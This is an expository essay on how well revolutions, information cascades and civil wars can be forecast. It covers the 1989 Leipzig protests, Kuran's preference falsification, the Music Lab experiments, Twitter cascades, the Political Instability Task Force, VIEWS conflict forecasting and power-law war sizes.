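The city had about half a million inhabitants. The attendance figures are rough (Deutschlandmuseum puts an early October crowd at 10,000, and other estimates for 9 October start at 40,000), but an error of a factor of two is small compared with a more than two-hundredfold rise in nine weeks.

*The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (Lohmann 1994) treats each march as public information about the regime. People knew how the regime had harmed them but not how many others had suffered. A large turnout suggested that many had, which encouraged more people to come the following Monday. On this account, how much turnout differs from expectations matters more than its size. People learn little from a march of 100,000 if everyone expected 100,000, but they learn more from a march of 20,000 if they expected 5,000. The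 presence of moderates also reveals much more than that of extremists, who would protest under almost any government.

Lohmann followed 42 Monday demonstrations through five cycles between 1989 and 1991. They dwindled after the regime's failings had become common knowledge, as her theory would predict. Other theories would predict the same, since the protesters had got most of what they wanted.

In Kuran's account, people conceal their opinion of the regime, while in hers they lack information about how bad it is. An analyst in August 1989 would have struggled under either theory, because the necessary information became public only as people marched.

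### Uncertain dates and uncertain risks

Unpredictable timing alone doesn't make the risk of a revolution harder to quantify than the risk of a technical failure. Engineers can estimate how often a diesel generator will fail to start without being able to predict the day it will happen.

Suppose there are a hundred autocracies. Half of them each have a 4% chance of revolution every year, and the other half have none. A forecaster who can't tell them apart can still learn from the record that about two fall every year. If she gives each country a 2% chance, she will be well calibrated over time. An insurer covering all hundred could use her number, but it is much less useful to an ambassador who wants to know whether the country he is posted to is at 4% or zero. Kuran's theory is mainly about the ambassador's problem, and it explains convincingly why that problem is so difficult.

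The insurer has a different difficulty because revolutions come in clusters. If each of the six East European regimes had an independent one-in-fifty chance of falling in any given year, all six would fall in the same year about once in 16 billion years. But their risks were linked. Gorbachev had made it plain that Soviet troops would no longer rescue them, and each success encouraged protesters in neighbouring countries. The mistaken assumption of independence also made the loss of Fukushima's generators look impossible.

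A small model that Lohmann built for her dispute with Opp raises a deeper problem. Ten people each have a private cost of protesting, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the regime falls if at least three take part. A change of regime is worth 1 to everybody. Each person protests if her cost is below a cutoff, C, which has to equal the probability that her own participation would be decisive:

36C²(1 − C)⁷ = C

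The equation has three solutions, at 0, about 0.036 and about 0.28. The cutoff is also the chance that any one person protests, so the probability of revolution is zero, about 0.5% or about 57%, depending on the solution. The people and what they stand to lose or gain are the same in all three cases, and only their expectations of each other differ. An analyst who knew everything about these ten people except those expectations still couldn't give a useful probability.

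Real societies may be less open-ended than that. The sociologist Jack Goldstone has long argued that observers can see the conditions for revolution, and so gauge the danger, even when they can't see the trigger. In *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991), he looked for states in financial trouble, quarrelling elites and populations ready to mobilise. Foran (1997) similarly applied a theory of Third World revolutions to countries where people had attempted a revolution, hadn't attempted one or still might.

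In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, Kuran agreed that structural conditions matter, but said that many countries share them and never have a revolution. The French sociologist François Chazel also gives the unpredictability thesis some credit, because it remains so uncertain whether a mobilisation will emerge at all. How well the structural approach works depends on how many false alarms it raises, which researchers try to measure with statistical models of instability.

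A few individual predictions are on record. In 1969 the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik asked whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984. It lasted until 1991, and the war with China that he expected never happened, but he was right that the state was fragile when most experts thought it solid. Kuran's 1989 paper quotes the economist Gordon Tullock's observation that inefficient regimes such as Albania's and North Korea's survive indefinitely if their elites stay united. North Korea's regime is still in power, but Albania's communists lost power within three years of the paper.

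People have also used threshold models to make forecasts. *China at the Tipping Point?*, published in January 2013, drew on the East German experience and concluded that the resilience of China's regime was approaching its limits. It also listed reasons why China might be different, including faster growth and more skilful police. More than thirteen years later, the Communist Party still governs. This doesn't refute the theory, since a country can stay near a tipping point without tipping, but it's hard to say how many years without a revolution would refute it.

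Kuran (1995), in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, wrote that he would be refuted by a theory that accurately predicts future revolutions, including when they will happen. This is a fair test of his claim about timing. It would not settle whether a model can distinguish countries at high risk of revolution from those at low risk, which matters more to a risk analyst, because a model could do that without predicting dates.

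### The organisers and the army

In *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, Tom Slee (2012) criticises threshold models for leaving out much of what researchers have learned about organisations, shared identity and trust in social movements. In Leipzig, for example, the church had for years given people a regular time and place to gather. The political scientist Jeffrey Kopstein, in *Workers' resistance and the demise of East Germany*, objects that rational choice models give intellectuals the leading role, and turns instead to the country's labour history. Analysts can count congregations and unions without knowing anyone's private opinions, so if organisations matter as much as these critics think, the risk may be easier to see than Kuran suggests.

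Slee also doubts Kuran and Lohmann's assumption that protesters are safer in larger crowds. A government may ignore a small protest and shoot at a big one. In June 1989, the Chinese army attacked enormous crowds in Tiananmen Square. Four months later, officials in Leipzig also had to decide whether to use force against protesters. Kuran's model can partly account for this because it gives a lieutenant in the capital more weight than a villager. He thinks Russia's monarchy fell in February 1917 because inexperienced recruits in the capital disappeared into the crowd. But the forecast may then depend on the thresholds of a few hundred officers, who have more reason than anyone to conceal them.

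Slee's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that before an uprising, a nation of people hiding their anger looks exactly like a contented one. If that is strictly true, preference falsification can explain any revolution after it happens but can't identify one beforehand.

### The Arab uprisings

On 17 December 2010 a Tunisian street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire. President Ben Ali fled four weeks later, and President Mubarak of Egypt resigned four weeks after that. In *Why Middle East Studies Missed the Arab Spring*, the Middle East specialist Gregory Gause admitted in 2011 that he and his colleagues had focused on explaining why Arab regimes were so durable. Kuran told Mounk that dozens of earlier self-immolations had no such effect. Bouazizi's was caught on video, and enough Tunisians identified with him for protests to spread.

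Kuran had predicted that revolutions would go on surprising people, and the Arab uprisings of 2011 did. His prediction was safe because it gave no date or place. A structural forecast that ranked the Arab regimes by type in 2010 would have done better than a random guess, since the rulers of Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Yemen all lost office within about a year, while all eight monarchies survived. But scholars mostly noticed this pattern afterwards, and several republics also survived.

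A few hundred people died in Tunisia's revolution. Protests began in Syria two months after Ben Ali fled, and the war that followed killed hundreds of thousands.

### Two ways of looking for hidden pressure

Pollsters use list experiments to get past preference falsification. They randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees a list of, say, four harmless statements, and the other sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the president." Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, not which ones. If the averages are 2.10 and 2.45, the pollster concludes that 35% agree with the sensitive statement.

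Keeping respondents' individual answers secret makes the pollster's estimate less precise. With 1,000 people in each group and typical variation in their answers, the 35% estimate has a margin of error of about nine points either way, compared with about two for a direct question to all 2,000.

The results can still be informative. *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) used list experiments in Russia in early 2015 and put support for the president at about 80%, within ten points of the figure from direct questions. The gap was much larger in China, where *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) found over 90% support for the Communist Party with direct questions and between 50% and 70% with list experiments. These studies are a partial answer to Slee, because they detect concealment without an uprising.

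But these list experiments measure private preferences, and Kuran's model also requires data on how each person would respond as others joined the opposition. The Chinese result is consistent with either great revolutionary potential or none. A list experiment on willingness to protest would come closer to measuring those responses, though people who have never seen a mass protest may not know whether they would join one.

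A second tool comes from physics and ecology. As some systems approach a tipping point they recover more and more slowly from small disturbances, which scientists call critical slowing down. If a fraction a of each disturbance survives into the next period, and random shocks have variance σ², the system's own variance is

σ² / (1 − a²)

As a approaches 1, the variance grows without limit and each reading becomes more like the one before it. Analysts can look for both signs without understanding the system.

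Looking for slower recovery from small disturbances should work on the bell-curve crowd described above. When the standard deviation of thresholds is 10, a handful of extra rioters shrinks to about a fifth of its size with each round of reactions. At 12.2, just short of the tipping point, nine-tenths of it remains after each round, and the variance in the number of rioters is five or six times as large. But Kuran allows for societies in which everybody sides with the government as long as the expected opposition is small. A minor scare there dies out immediately, however near the tipping point is, so an analyst would see no slowing.

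Evidence from real societies is mixed. Downey, Haas and Shennan (2016) found both warning signs, rising variability and slowing recovery, before population collapses in Neolithic Europe, using radiocarbon dates as a stand-in for population. Guttal and colleagues (2016) found that variability rose before stock market crashes but recovery did not slow. Both teams studied collapses they already knew about, and Boettiger and Hastings (2012) have shown that selecting such cases makes chance patterns look like warnings. A forecaster would need to know how often the same signs appear in societies that didn't collapse.

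She would also need a long run of regular measurements, but only seven Mondays fell between the first Monday march in Leipzig and the opening of the Wall. For 36 years before that march, the number of marchers had been close to zero.

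## Music markets and online sharing: experiments that rerun the same cascade

Nobody can rerun the autumn of 1989 a hundred times and count how often the Berlin Wall stays up, so historians who disagree about whether the East German regime was bound to fall or just unlucky have only one outcome to argue about. A pop song's success is much easier to rerun, and Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did so with a website called Music Lab in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*.

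### One list of songs, eight worlds

The site offered 48 songs by obscure bands. Visitors, most of whom came from a website popular with American teenagers, could play any song, rate it, and then download it. The site randomly assigned a fifth of them to an independent condition, where they saw only the names of the bands and songs. It assigned a tenth to each of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero.

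The researchers did this twice, with 14,341 participants in total and about 700 in each world. Experiment 1 displayed the songs in a grid in random order. Experiment 2 listed them in a column with the most downloaded at the top.

The independent condition showed how popular each song was when listeners couldn't copy one another. The eight worlds had the same songs and comparable groups of listeners, so if a song did well in one world and badly in another, the difference was due to chance.

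Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song gets the same number of downloads and close to 1 when a single song gets them all. They measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's market share between two worlds. The figures below come from Salganik and Watts (2009), *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, and Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*.

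| | Gini, independent | Gini, eight worlds | Unpredictability, independent | Unpredictability, eight worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 0.25 | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |
| Experiment 2 | 0.20 | 0.45 to 0.56 | 0.4 points | 1.3 points |

With 48 songs, the average market share is about 2.1%, so a difference of 1.3 percentage points is more than half of an average song's downloads. The independent figures aren't zero because any two groups of 700 people differ a little in taste.

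The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th in the independent condition but first in one world and 40th in another.

There is strong evidence that seeing the counts makes success less predictable, but weaker evidence that a stronger signal makes it even less predictable. Unpredictability rose by about 50% from Experiment 1 to Experiment 2, but Salganik and Watts acknowledge that this increase falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The participants also differed (36% were female in Experiment 1 and 74% in Experiment 2), and sorting the list changed more than the social signal, because people tend to click on whatever is at the top. Krumme and colleagues found that they did so even in the independent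 condition, where the order was random.

A third experiment, with 2,930 mostly older participants, produced about as much inequality as Experiment 2 but less unpredictability. Salganik and Watts suspect this was because these people listened to twice as many songs, so fewer good ones went unnoticed. If so, the effect of luck depends partly on how much people check for themselves.

In the study that *Leading the Herd Astray* describes, the experimenters also misled participants by inverting the popularity rankings partway through. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered.

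### How sensible people copy a mistake

Even people who reason carefully can make a mediocre song number one, as the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed in 1992. They called the process an informational cascade.

Suppose restaurant A is better than restaurant B, but nobody knows this. Each diner gets a private tip about which is better, and tips are right two-thirds of the time. The diners choose one after another, and each sees where earlier diners went but not their tips.

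1. Ann's tip is wrong, so she goes to B.
2. Ben's tip favours A. He can infer that Ann's favoured B, so the evidence is balanced. He tosses a coin and goes to B.
3. Cara's tip favours A. She sees two people in B. Ann's tip must have favoured B, and Ben's probably did too, since he would have gone to B for certain with a tip for B and only half the time with a tip for A. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that B is better is 56%, so she goes to B.
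4. Dan reasons exactly as Cara did. So does everyone after him, whatever their tips.

The whole town eats at the worse restaurant, even though two of the first three tips were correct. Nobody after Ben adds any information, because Cara and Dan would have gone to B whichever tip they got.

If many towns went through this, about 29% would settle on the worse restaurant. A single diner relying on her own tip would be wrong 33% of the time, so a crowd of thousands would do only slightly better than one person. If the diners had pooled their tips, a large crowd would almost never be wrong.

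The diners' consensus is also fragile. A newcomer whose tips are right three-quarters of the time should follow a tip for A, even if the crowd chooses otherwise. If the others know how good his tips are, his choice could start to persuade them to switch to A.

Colbaugh and Glass (2009), in *Predictive Analysis for Social Processes I*, show that people who infer quality from others' choices behave as if they had thresholds, like the rioters in Granovetter's model. The rioters need safety in numbers, but people inferring quality need only be unsure, so a belief can spread this way even where nobody would punish dissent.

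Salganik and colleagues call their results reminiscent of informational cascades but not identical to them, since Music Lab's visitors could listen before choosing. Krumme and colleagues argue that the counts influenced which songs people tried but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. Their main evidence is that a song's chance of being played was unrelated to its chance of being downloaded once played. This finding comes from the independent condition, where nobody saw any counts, so it is weak evidence of the counts' effects.

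An analyst who knew these rules could put the chance of a bad outcome at 29%, even though she couldn't say which towns would have one. But she would need to know how reliable the tips are and who can see whose choice, and people rarely know either about a real society.

### Missing information and luck

When a forecast of a cascade fails, the forecaster may have lacked data, or the outcome may have been partly random. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, set out to separate the two. They treat success, S, as a mixture of skill, Q, which covers every stable feature of the thing that spreads, and luck. The share of the variation due to luck is

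F = (average variance of S among cases with the same Q) / (total variance of S)

F ranges from 0, when skill decides everything, to 1, when luck does. A forecaster who knows each case's skill exactly can explain only the remaining share of the variance, R² = 1 − F.

They then tried to forecast how often Twitter users would retweet a link, using 852 million tweets from February 2015. They trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last. The link's topic had almost no predictive value (R² below 0.05). Basic facts about the poster, such as follower count, brought R² close to 0.2. Adding how widely the poster's earlier tweets had spread brought it to 0.42, or 0.48 for the subset of tweets with the fullest data. Past success alone predicted retweets almost as well as all the predictors combined.

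Martin and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the remaining variation is luck. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because the result shows only that the features they added were uninformative. A measure they didn't have, such as what else was in the news that hour, might have explained some of the variation.

They simulated eight billion cascades on an artificial network of seven million users to find out how well a perfect forecaster could do. Each post spread like an infection, and its contagiousness stood for its quality. When all posts were equally contagious, and the forecaster knew this and who had posted each one, R² was about 0.93. When contagiousness varied by just 15% between posts, R² fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew each post's exact contagiousness. This is probably because more contagious posts produce larger cascades, whose sizes vary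 more. In one set of simulations, R² also fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the error in estimating contagiousness increased from 20% to 30%.

These limits depend on a simple model of contagion, and R² is very sensitive to a few enormous cascades. They also concern individual posts, which matter less to a risk analyst than they might seem to. An earlier Twitter study by Eytan Bakshy and colleagues explained only about a third of the variation in cascade size, but Martin and colleagues note that its average predictions matched the average results almost perfectly (R² of 0.98). The model could predict the average outcome for a thousand similar posts much better than the outcome for any one of them. Twitter supplies a huge number of cascades for calibrating such a model, but a forecaster of revolutions has very few.

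### Forecasting a cascade that has begun

Forecasters do much better if they can wait for a cascade to start. In *Can Cascades Be Predicted?* (2014), Justin Cheng and colleagues tried to predict whether a photo with a given number of reshares on Facebook would reach about twice that number. Around half do, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. With data on the first five reshares, their model was right nearly 80% of the time, and data on more reshares made it more accurate. The speed of the early sharing was especially informative.

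Doubling is a modest increase, however. A photo needs ten doublings to get from 5 reshares to 5,120. If half of the photos fail to double at each step, about one in a thousand reaches 5,120. A forecaster who is usually right about the next doubling may still know little about the tenth.

Colbaugh, Glass and Ormerod (2009) found something similar in the Music Lab data. In *Predictability and Prediction for an Experimental Cultural Market*, they waited until the mean number of downloads per song in a world was at least 1.1 times the median, which shows that a few songs are pulling ahead. They then predicted that the current leader would win. They report that these predictions, made after about 5% of the downloads, were correct in nine of the ten worlds with strong social influence.

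That figure is hard to reconcile with *Predictability in an 'Unpredictable' Artificial Cultural Market* (Ormerod and Glass, 2009), in which two of the same researchers report results world by world for nearly the same rule. The sole leader at that point won in four of the eight worlds from Experiment 2 and in one of the two from the later experiment. Counting every world where the eventual winner was tied for the lead raises the total to eight out of ten at most. Even five out of ten is far better than a random guess, which would be right one time in 48. The rule never picked out a sole winner in the eight worlds of Experiment 1 or in the independent condition. Although social influence made the winner harder to predict at the start, it made prediction easier soon afterwards.

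Colbaugh and colleagues also tried to forecast the final market shares of the five most successful songs in each world. The songs' shares after the first 15% of the data explained about 80% of the variation in their final shares, while popularity in the independent condition explained less than half. But they chose those songs after the experiment had finished, and a real forecaster would not know which five to look at.

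Their model shows why early leads last. In a market with two songs, the next visitor downloads song A with probability

P(A) = βπ + (1 − β)f

Here f is A's current share of downloads, π is the share it would get if nobody saw the counts, and β is the weight people give to their own taste. The expected gap between f and π shrinks in proportion to n^(−β), where n is the number of downloads so far. Suppose the two songs are equally appealing, so π is 50%, but A happens to get seven of the first ten downloads, which puts f 20 percentage points above π. The expected gap falls to 10 points by about the 40th download if β is 0.5, but takes about 10,000 downloads to do so if β is 0.1.

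This helps answer an objection to the idea of lock-in. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* points out that if enough people pick the best option over the popular one, they give others a reason to do the same, and the best option can grow from a small minority to take the lead. In the two-song model, this correction always happens eventually if people give their own taste any weight, but a society may do a great deal of damage while 10,000 people make their choices.

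Martin and colleagues call forecasting from early results "peeking". They compare it to predicting a film's total earnings after its opening weekend, which helps a studio plan the rest of the release but not choose which film to make. An analyst deciding in 1985 how much to spend on preparing for revolutions needed a forecast made before any revolution began, but an embassy planning an evacuation in October 1989 could have used one updated with early events, if it arrived in time. Five per cent of Experiment 2 was about four days. In Leipzig, five per cent of the time from the first Monday march to the opening of the Wall was just over two days, less than the week between marches.

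### Simulated societies

Analysts who can't rerun real history might rerun a simulated one. An agent-based model simulates many people who follow set rules and interact with each other. Krumme and colleagues built one for Music Lab, in which listeners pick a song based on its title, position and download count, then decide whether to download it based on its quality. Their simulated worlds had an average Gini coefficient of 0.52 in Experiment 2, compared with 0.51 in the real ones, and unpredictability of 1.2 points, compared with 1.3.

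This is a close match, but the modelers chose the strength of the social signal to fit those results. The best value was 900 for Experiment 1 and 200 for Experiment 2, and they would not have known the second value without running Experiment 2. Several other models, built on different assumptions, fit the same data. *A hypernetwork-based urn model for explaining collective dynamics* simulates 500 parallel worlds and also finds that outcomes become less predictable as social influence grows. This agreement supports the theory by suggesting that the pattern doesn't depend on the details. But it also means that reproducing the pattern is poor evidence that a given model has the details right, and a forecaster needs those details to estimate a probability.

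Researchers have recently replaced the simple rules with language models, which can play people with biographies and opinions. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) built agents from two-hour interviews with about a thousand Americans. The agents matched their subjects' answers to a standard social survey 85% as well as the subjects reproduced their own answers two weeks later. *AgentSociety* (2025) ran more than 10,000 agents in a simulated society and compared the results with real-world findings on topics such as political polarisation and the response to a hurricane.

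A simulation that imitates individuals well may still get the crowd wrong. Salganik and Watts give the example of auctions, where a high starting price can lead to a lower sale price, even though psychologists have shown that a high starting figure makes people value an object more. Small errors in how much people differ may matter too, as they did in Granovetter's bell-curve crowd. If language-model agents are slightly too alike, a simulation could match the average opinion but give a badly wrong estimate of the chance of a riot.

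Simulations of past events are also weak tests, because the outcome may be in the language model's training data. In a 2025 review of language-model simulations, Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg found that many studies judged only subjectively whether the agents' behaviour was believable, and that even the most rigorous checks were inadequate. A stronger test would be to rerun Music Lab with new songs and publish the simulated spread of outcomes before recruiting the human participants. This would still test only whether the simulator can forecast music downloads.

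### From songs to beliefs

All eight worlds in Music Lab's Experiment 2 ended up with a Gini coefficient between 0.45 and 0.56, so someone who had seen a few of them could have predicted fairly easily how unequally success would be spread across songs in the next, without any idea which song would win. An analyst could have estimated the total harm well from that forecast if every hit did equal harm, but some beliefs do far more harm than others. If a country is sure to take up some new health fad, and one fad in fifty is deadly, the harm depends almost entirely on which fad it takes up.

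The stakes also differ, but it isn't clear whether this makes luck matter more or less. People might check more carefully before refusing a vaccine or joining an uprising than before downloading a song, where a bad choice does no harm. The third experiment suggests that more checking would reduce the role of luck. But visitors to Music Lab could listen to a song and decide whether they liked it. People can't try out a new government in advance, and a parent can't observe what would have happened to her child without the vaccine. People who can't check for themselves have more reason to rely on what others do.

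People may also be wrong about what others do. Music Lab showed participants accurate download counts, except when the experimenters deliberately reversed them. East Germans had no such count of each other's opinions.

The eight worlds also had no influence on each other, so each provided separate evidence of how the same songs could fare. Because countries do influence each other, an analyst can learn much less about the odds from the six linked revolutions of 1989 than from six independent worlds.

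## Civil wars and state collapse: counting rare events and estimating their size

Researchers who study civil war have far more cases to count than the six linked revolutions of 1989. The Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics funded by the US Central Intelligence Agency, identified 141 outbreaks of serious instability worldwide between 1955 and 2003. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) uses these outbreaks to build a model that identifies at-risk countries two years in advance. The model builds on the structural approach to revolutions that the paper's lead author, Jack Goldstone, has long defended.

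### What counts as an onset

The Task Force counts fighting that involves the state's forces as a civil war if it kills at least 1,000 people in total and at least 100 a year. The war begins in the first year with 100 deaths. The Task Force also counts genocides and "adverse regime changes", such as the collapse of central authority in Somalia or a fall of at least six points within three years on a 21-point scale of democracy. Events that overlap, or that follow each other within five years, count as one episode.

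Rules this specific should lead two researchers to nearly the same list, which no one can achieve for collapses of trust. The list still has some odd features. Peaceful moves to democracy don't count, so Romania's is the only one of the six East European revolutions of 1989 to appear. The United Kingdom is listed as having an ethnic war from 1971 to 1982. Rwanda has a single episode of instability from October 1990 to July 2001, so the genocide of 1994, which killed at least half a million people, does not count as a new onset.

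The 141 episodes began in about 7,500 country-years (one country observed for one year), so the base rate is 1.9% a year.

### Four variables

Because onsets are rare, the Task Force borrowed a method from medicine. For each onset, the researchers randomly chose three stable countries from the same region and year, then compared conditions in all four countries two years before the onset. They had suitable data for 117 onsets and so used 351 stable cases. Most of the onsets they dropped were in newly independent countries, such as Bosnia in 1992, because these countries had no earlier record.

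They tested a large number of variables and kept four:

- **Type of regime.** The riskiest type was a partial democracy with factionalism, where rival blocs compete in elections but treat politics as winner-take-all. Its odds of an onset were 37 times those of a full autocracy.
- **Infant mortality.** A country with a higher rate than three-quarters of the others had nearly seven times the odds of one with a lower rate than three-quarters.
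- **Conflict next door.** Having at least four neighbours with armed conflicts multiplied the odds by 22.
- **Discrimination by the state.** This roughly doubled the odds.

Some of these figures are very imprecise, such as the one for conflict in neighboring countries, which has a 95% interval of 3.4 to 142. But income, ethnic diversity, oil exports and inflation added nothing useful once these four factors were in the model, and neural networks did not predict substantially better.

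Goldstone and colleagues set the warning threshold so that the model misclassified onsets and stable cases at about the same rate. The model correctly classified 80.3% of onsets and 81.8% of stable cases. When it forecast four years ahead instead of two, accuracy fell only to about 75%.

The political scientist James Vreeland objected that the coding of factionalism counts low-level violence, such as the intimidation of voters, so the model may be using violence to predict violence. When Goldstone and colleagues added separate measures of unrest, the effect of regime type hardly changed. This answers Vreeland's objection well, but hindsight could still affect the coding, because anyone who codes the politics of the 1960s decades later may know which countries collapsed.

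To simulate real forecasting, the researchers also estimated the model for each year from 1995 to 2004 using only earlier data, then ranked every eligible country by risk. Of the 21 onsets in that period, 18 occurred in countries ranked in the riskiest fifth. This test is weaker than it seems, because the researchers had chosen the four variables using data that ran to 2003. Four of the 21 onsets were added to the list only in a later update, and three of those four occurred in countries ranked in the riskiest fifth. That is encouraging, but four cases are too few to establish much.

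### Thirty-four warnings

Suppose there are 160 countries, 2% of them have an onset each year, and a model is right 80% of the time about both onsets and quiet years. On average, a year looks like this:

| | Onset | No onset | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 2.6 | 31.4 | 33.9 |
| No warning | 0.6 | 125.4 | 126.1 |
| Total | 3.2 | 156.8 | 160 |

The model gives about 34 warnings, and between two and three come true. Bayes' theorem gives the exact share:

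P(onset, given a warning) = (0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.98) ≈ 7.5%

Quiet countries are so common that a 20% error rate among them produces far more false alarms than there are real onsets. For half its warnings to be correct while still catching 80% of onsets, the model would have to classify 98.4% of quiet countries correctly. A model that never issued a warning would be right 98% of the time, so overall accuracy is a useless measure here.

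The Task Force's own test produced almost the same result as this example. Of the 251 warnings its model gave from 1995 to 2004, 18 (7.2%) came true.

In the paper's matched samples, 87% of the cases in the riskiest tenth had an onset. This figure is easy to misread because the base rate of onsets is a quarter in those samples but only about 2% across the world's country-years. Among all eligible countries from 1995 to 2004, the riskiest tenth had 14 onsets in about 125 country-years, or 11%.

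A warning that comes true 7.5% of the time can still be useful. Civil war is about 15 times as likely to break out in a country with a warning as in one without. Suppose an aid agency can spend €1 million storing supplies in a country, which saves €20 million if war breaks out. The expected saving is about €1.5 million in a country with a warning, €400,000 in a country chosen at random and €100,000 in a country without a warning, so storing supplies is worthwhile only where there is a warning. Spending €10 million to evacuate staff for the same €20 million benefit would not be worthwhile even there, because the expected saving would still be about €1.5 million.

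Many false alarms are also followed by an onset after the forecast period. Goldstone and colleagues estimate that almost half the countries that enter the riskiest tenth have an onset within five years, and nearly 70% within ten. A constant risk of 11% a year would produce about the same figures.

### Forecasting deaths by the month

The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) run jointly, has the harder task of forecasting deaths from armed conflict each month, up to three years ahead. The forecasts cover every country and, in Africa and the Middle East, also grid squares about 55 kilometres across.

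The VIEWS team has held two competitions to find better methods. In the first, 15 teams forecast changes in the number of deaths, according to *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* (2022). *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the models did worse on common measures than a "no-change" forecast. Even sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks in places that had been peaceful. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition* reports that combining the entries produced a forecast significantly better than the average entry.

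For the second competition, 13 teams gave a full probability distribution for each month from July 2024 to June 2025. Hegre and colleagues explain that a single number isn't enough because a 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 60% chance of two deaths both average 1.2 deaths but require very different preparations.

The organisers compared the entries with very simple methods. One, called Conflictology, takes a country's 12 most recent monthly death counts and gives each a one-in-twelve chance of recurring. In February 2025, PRIO reported that Conflictology was leading the rankings for both countries and grid squares.

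If a country has had no deaths for a year, Conflictology puts the chance of any deaths next month at zero. The leading method therefore could not foresee a war in a peaceful country, which is when a warning would be most useful. The scoring rule helps to explain how it could lead anyway. For a forecast with cumulative distribution F and an actual death toll y, the score is

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

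The bracketed term is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise, and lower scores are better. Suppose a peaceful country has a 1% chance each month of an outbreak that kills 1,000 people. One forecaster always predicts zero deaths, and another gives the true odds. In a quiet month, the first scores 0 and the second 0.1. In a month with an outbreak, the first scores 1,000 and the second 980. The second forecaster has a better average score, but only slightly (9.9 against 10), and she stays behind until an outbreak occurs. There is an 89% chance that a whole year passes without one.

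Some entrants have since reported better results. In *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025) found that, at the level of grid squares, their models consistently beat benchmarks based on conflict history. The margins were tiny in absolute terms, but the team's simulations suggest that they reflect real improvements in areas with conflict. These results need not contradict the February 2025 standings, which covered only the first months of live forecasting, because the team also made forecasts for 2018 to 2023, years whose outcomes were already known.

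Most of these systems' predictive accuracy comes from data on past violence. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) reports how well versions of VIEWS rank places by risk, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A baseline model scored 0.63. Adding the history of conflict raised this to 0.89, and the full system reached 0.95. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) describes HydraNet, a neural network that uses only patterns of past conflict but outperforms the 2020 version of VIEWS on the main measure. HydraNet and VIEWS both clearly beat a no-change forecast on most measures, though less clearly on the Brier score.

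Mittermaier and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters are better at identifying where violence is likely than when it will start. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) favours forecasting six months ahead and suggests that a year is probably too far ahead to predict the course of a conflict reliably. The Task Force could look two years ahead because it asked which countries were fragile, and fragility changes slowly.

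### Wars without an average size

A count of onsets gives Romania's brief revolution the same weight as a war that lasts decades. Expected harm also depends on how many people die, and a few wars dominate the total. Between August 2024 and July 2025, 77 countries had at least one death from conflict, according to *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025). Ukraine had 57,166 deaths, more than three times as many as Israel and Palestine, which came next with 17,427.

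Researchers often describe the sizes of wars with a power law. If m is the smallest war they count, the chance that a war kills more than x people is

P(X > x) = (m / x)^α

The exponent α determines how quickly wars become rarer as they get larger. If m = 1,000 and α = 1, the chance halves each time x doubles. Half of all wars kill between 1,000 and 2,000 people, a quarter kill between 2,000 and 4,000, and so on. Each band is half as likely as the one before, but its wars are twice as deadly, so every band adds the same amount to the average, about 693 deaths. There is no last band, so the average is infinite. If α is below 1, each band adds more than the one before. The average is finite only if α is above 1, in which case it equals αm / (α − 1).

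The average death toll of any real set of wars is finite. But if the underlying distribution has an infinite mean, the average never settles as more wars are added, because eventually a new war is far larger than all the earlier ones. The table compares war deaths with height, which has no heavy tail. The wars are invented, but the largest is on the scale of the Second World War in battle deaths.

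| | Average of 20 cases | The 21st case | Average of all 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult height | 170 cm | 272 cm, the tallest person on record | 175 cm |
| Deaths in a war | 50,000 | 15 million | 762,000 |

It would take 278 more wars of 50,000 deaths each to bring the average back down to 100,000.

*Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) estimates α at about 0.53 for the larger wars between states from 1823 to 2003. (The paper reports 1.53, the exponent of the probability density, which is higher by one.) *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) puts α at roughly 0.4 to 0.7 for violent conflicts of all kinds over the past 2,000 years. Taken at face value, both estimates imply an infinite mean.

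These estimates are relevant to a dispute about whether war is declining. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has fallen over history, and many scholars call the period since 1945 the "long peace". Clauset found that such a period could easily occur by chance even if the underlying danger had never changed. He estimated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be statistically significant. Cirillo and Taleb found no trend in the gaps between large conflicts. If world wars came at random about once a century, the chance of having none in the 81 years since 1945 would be 44%.

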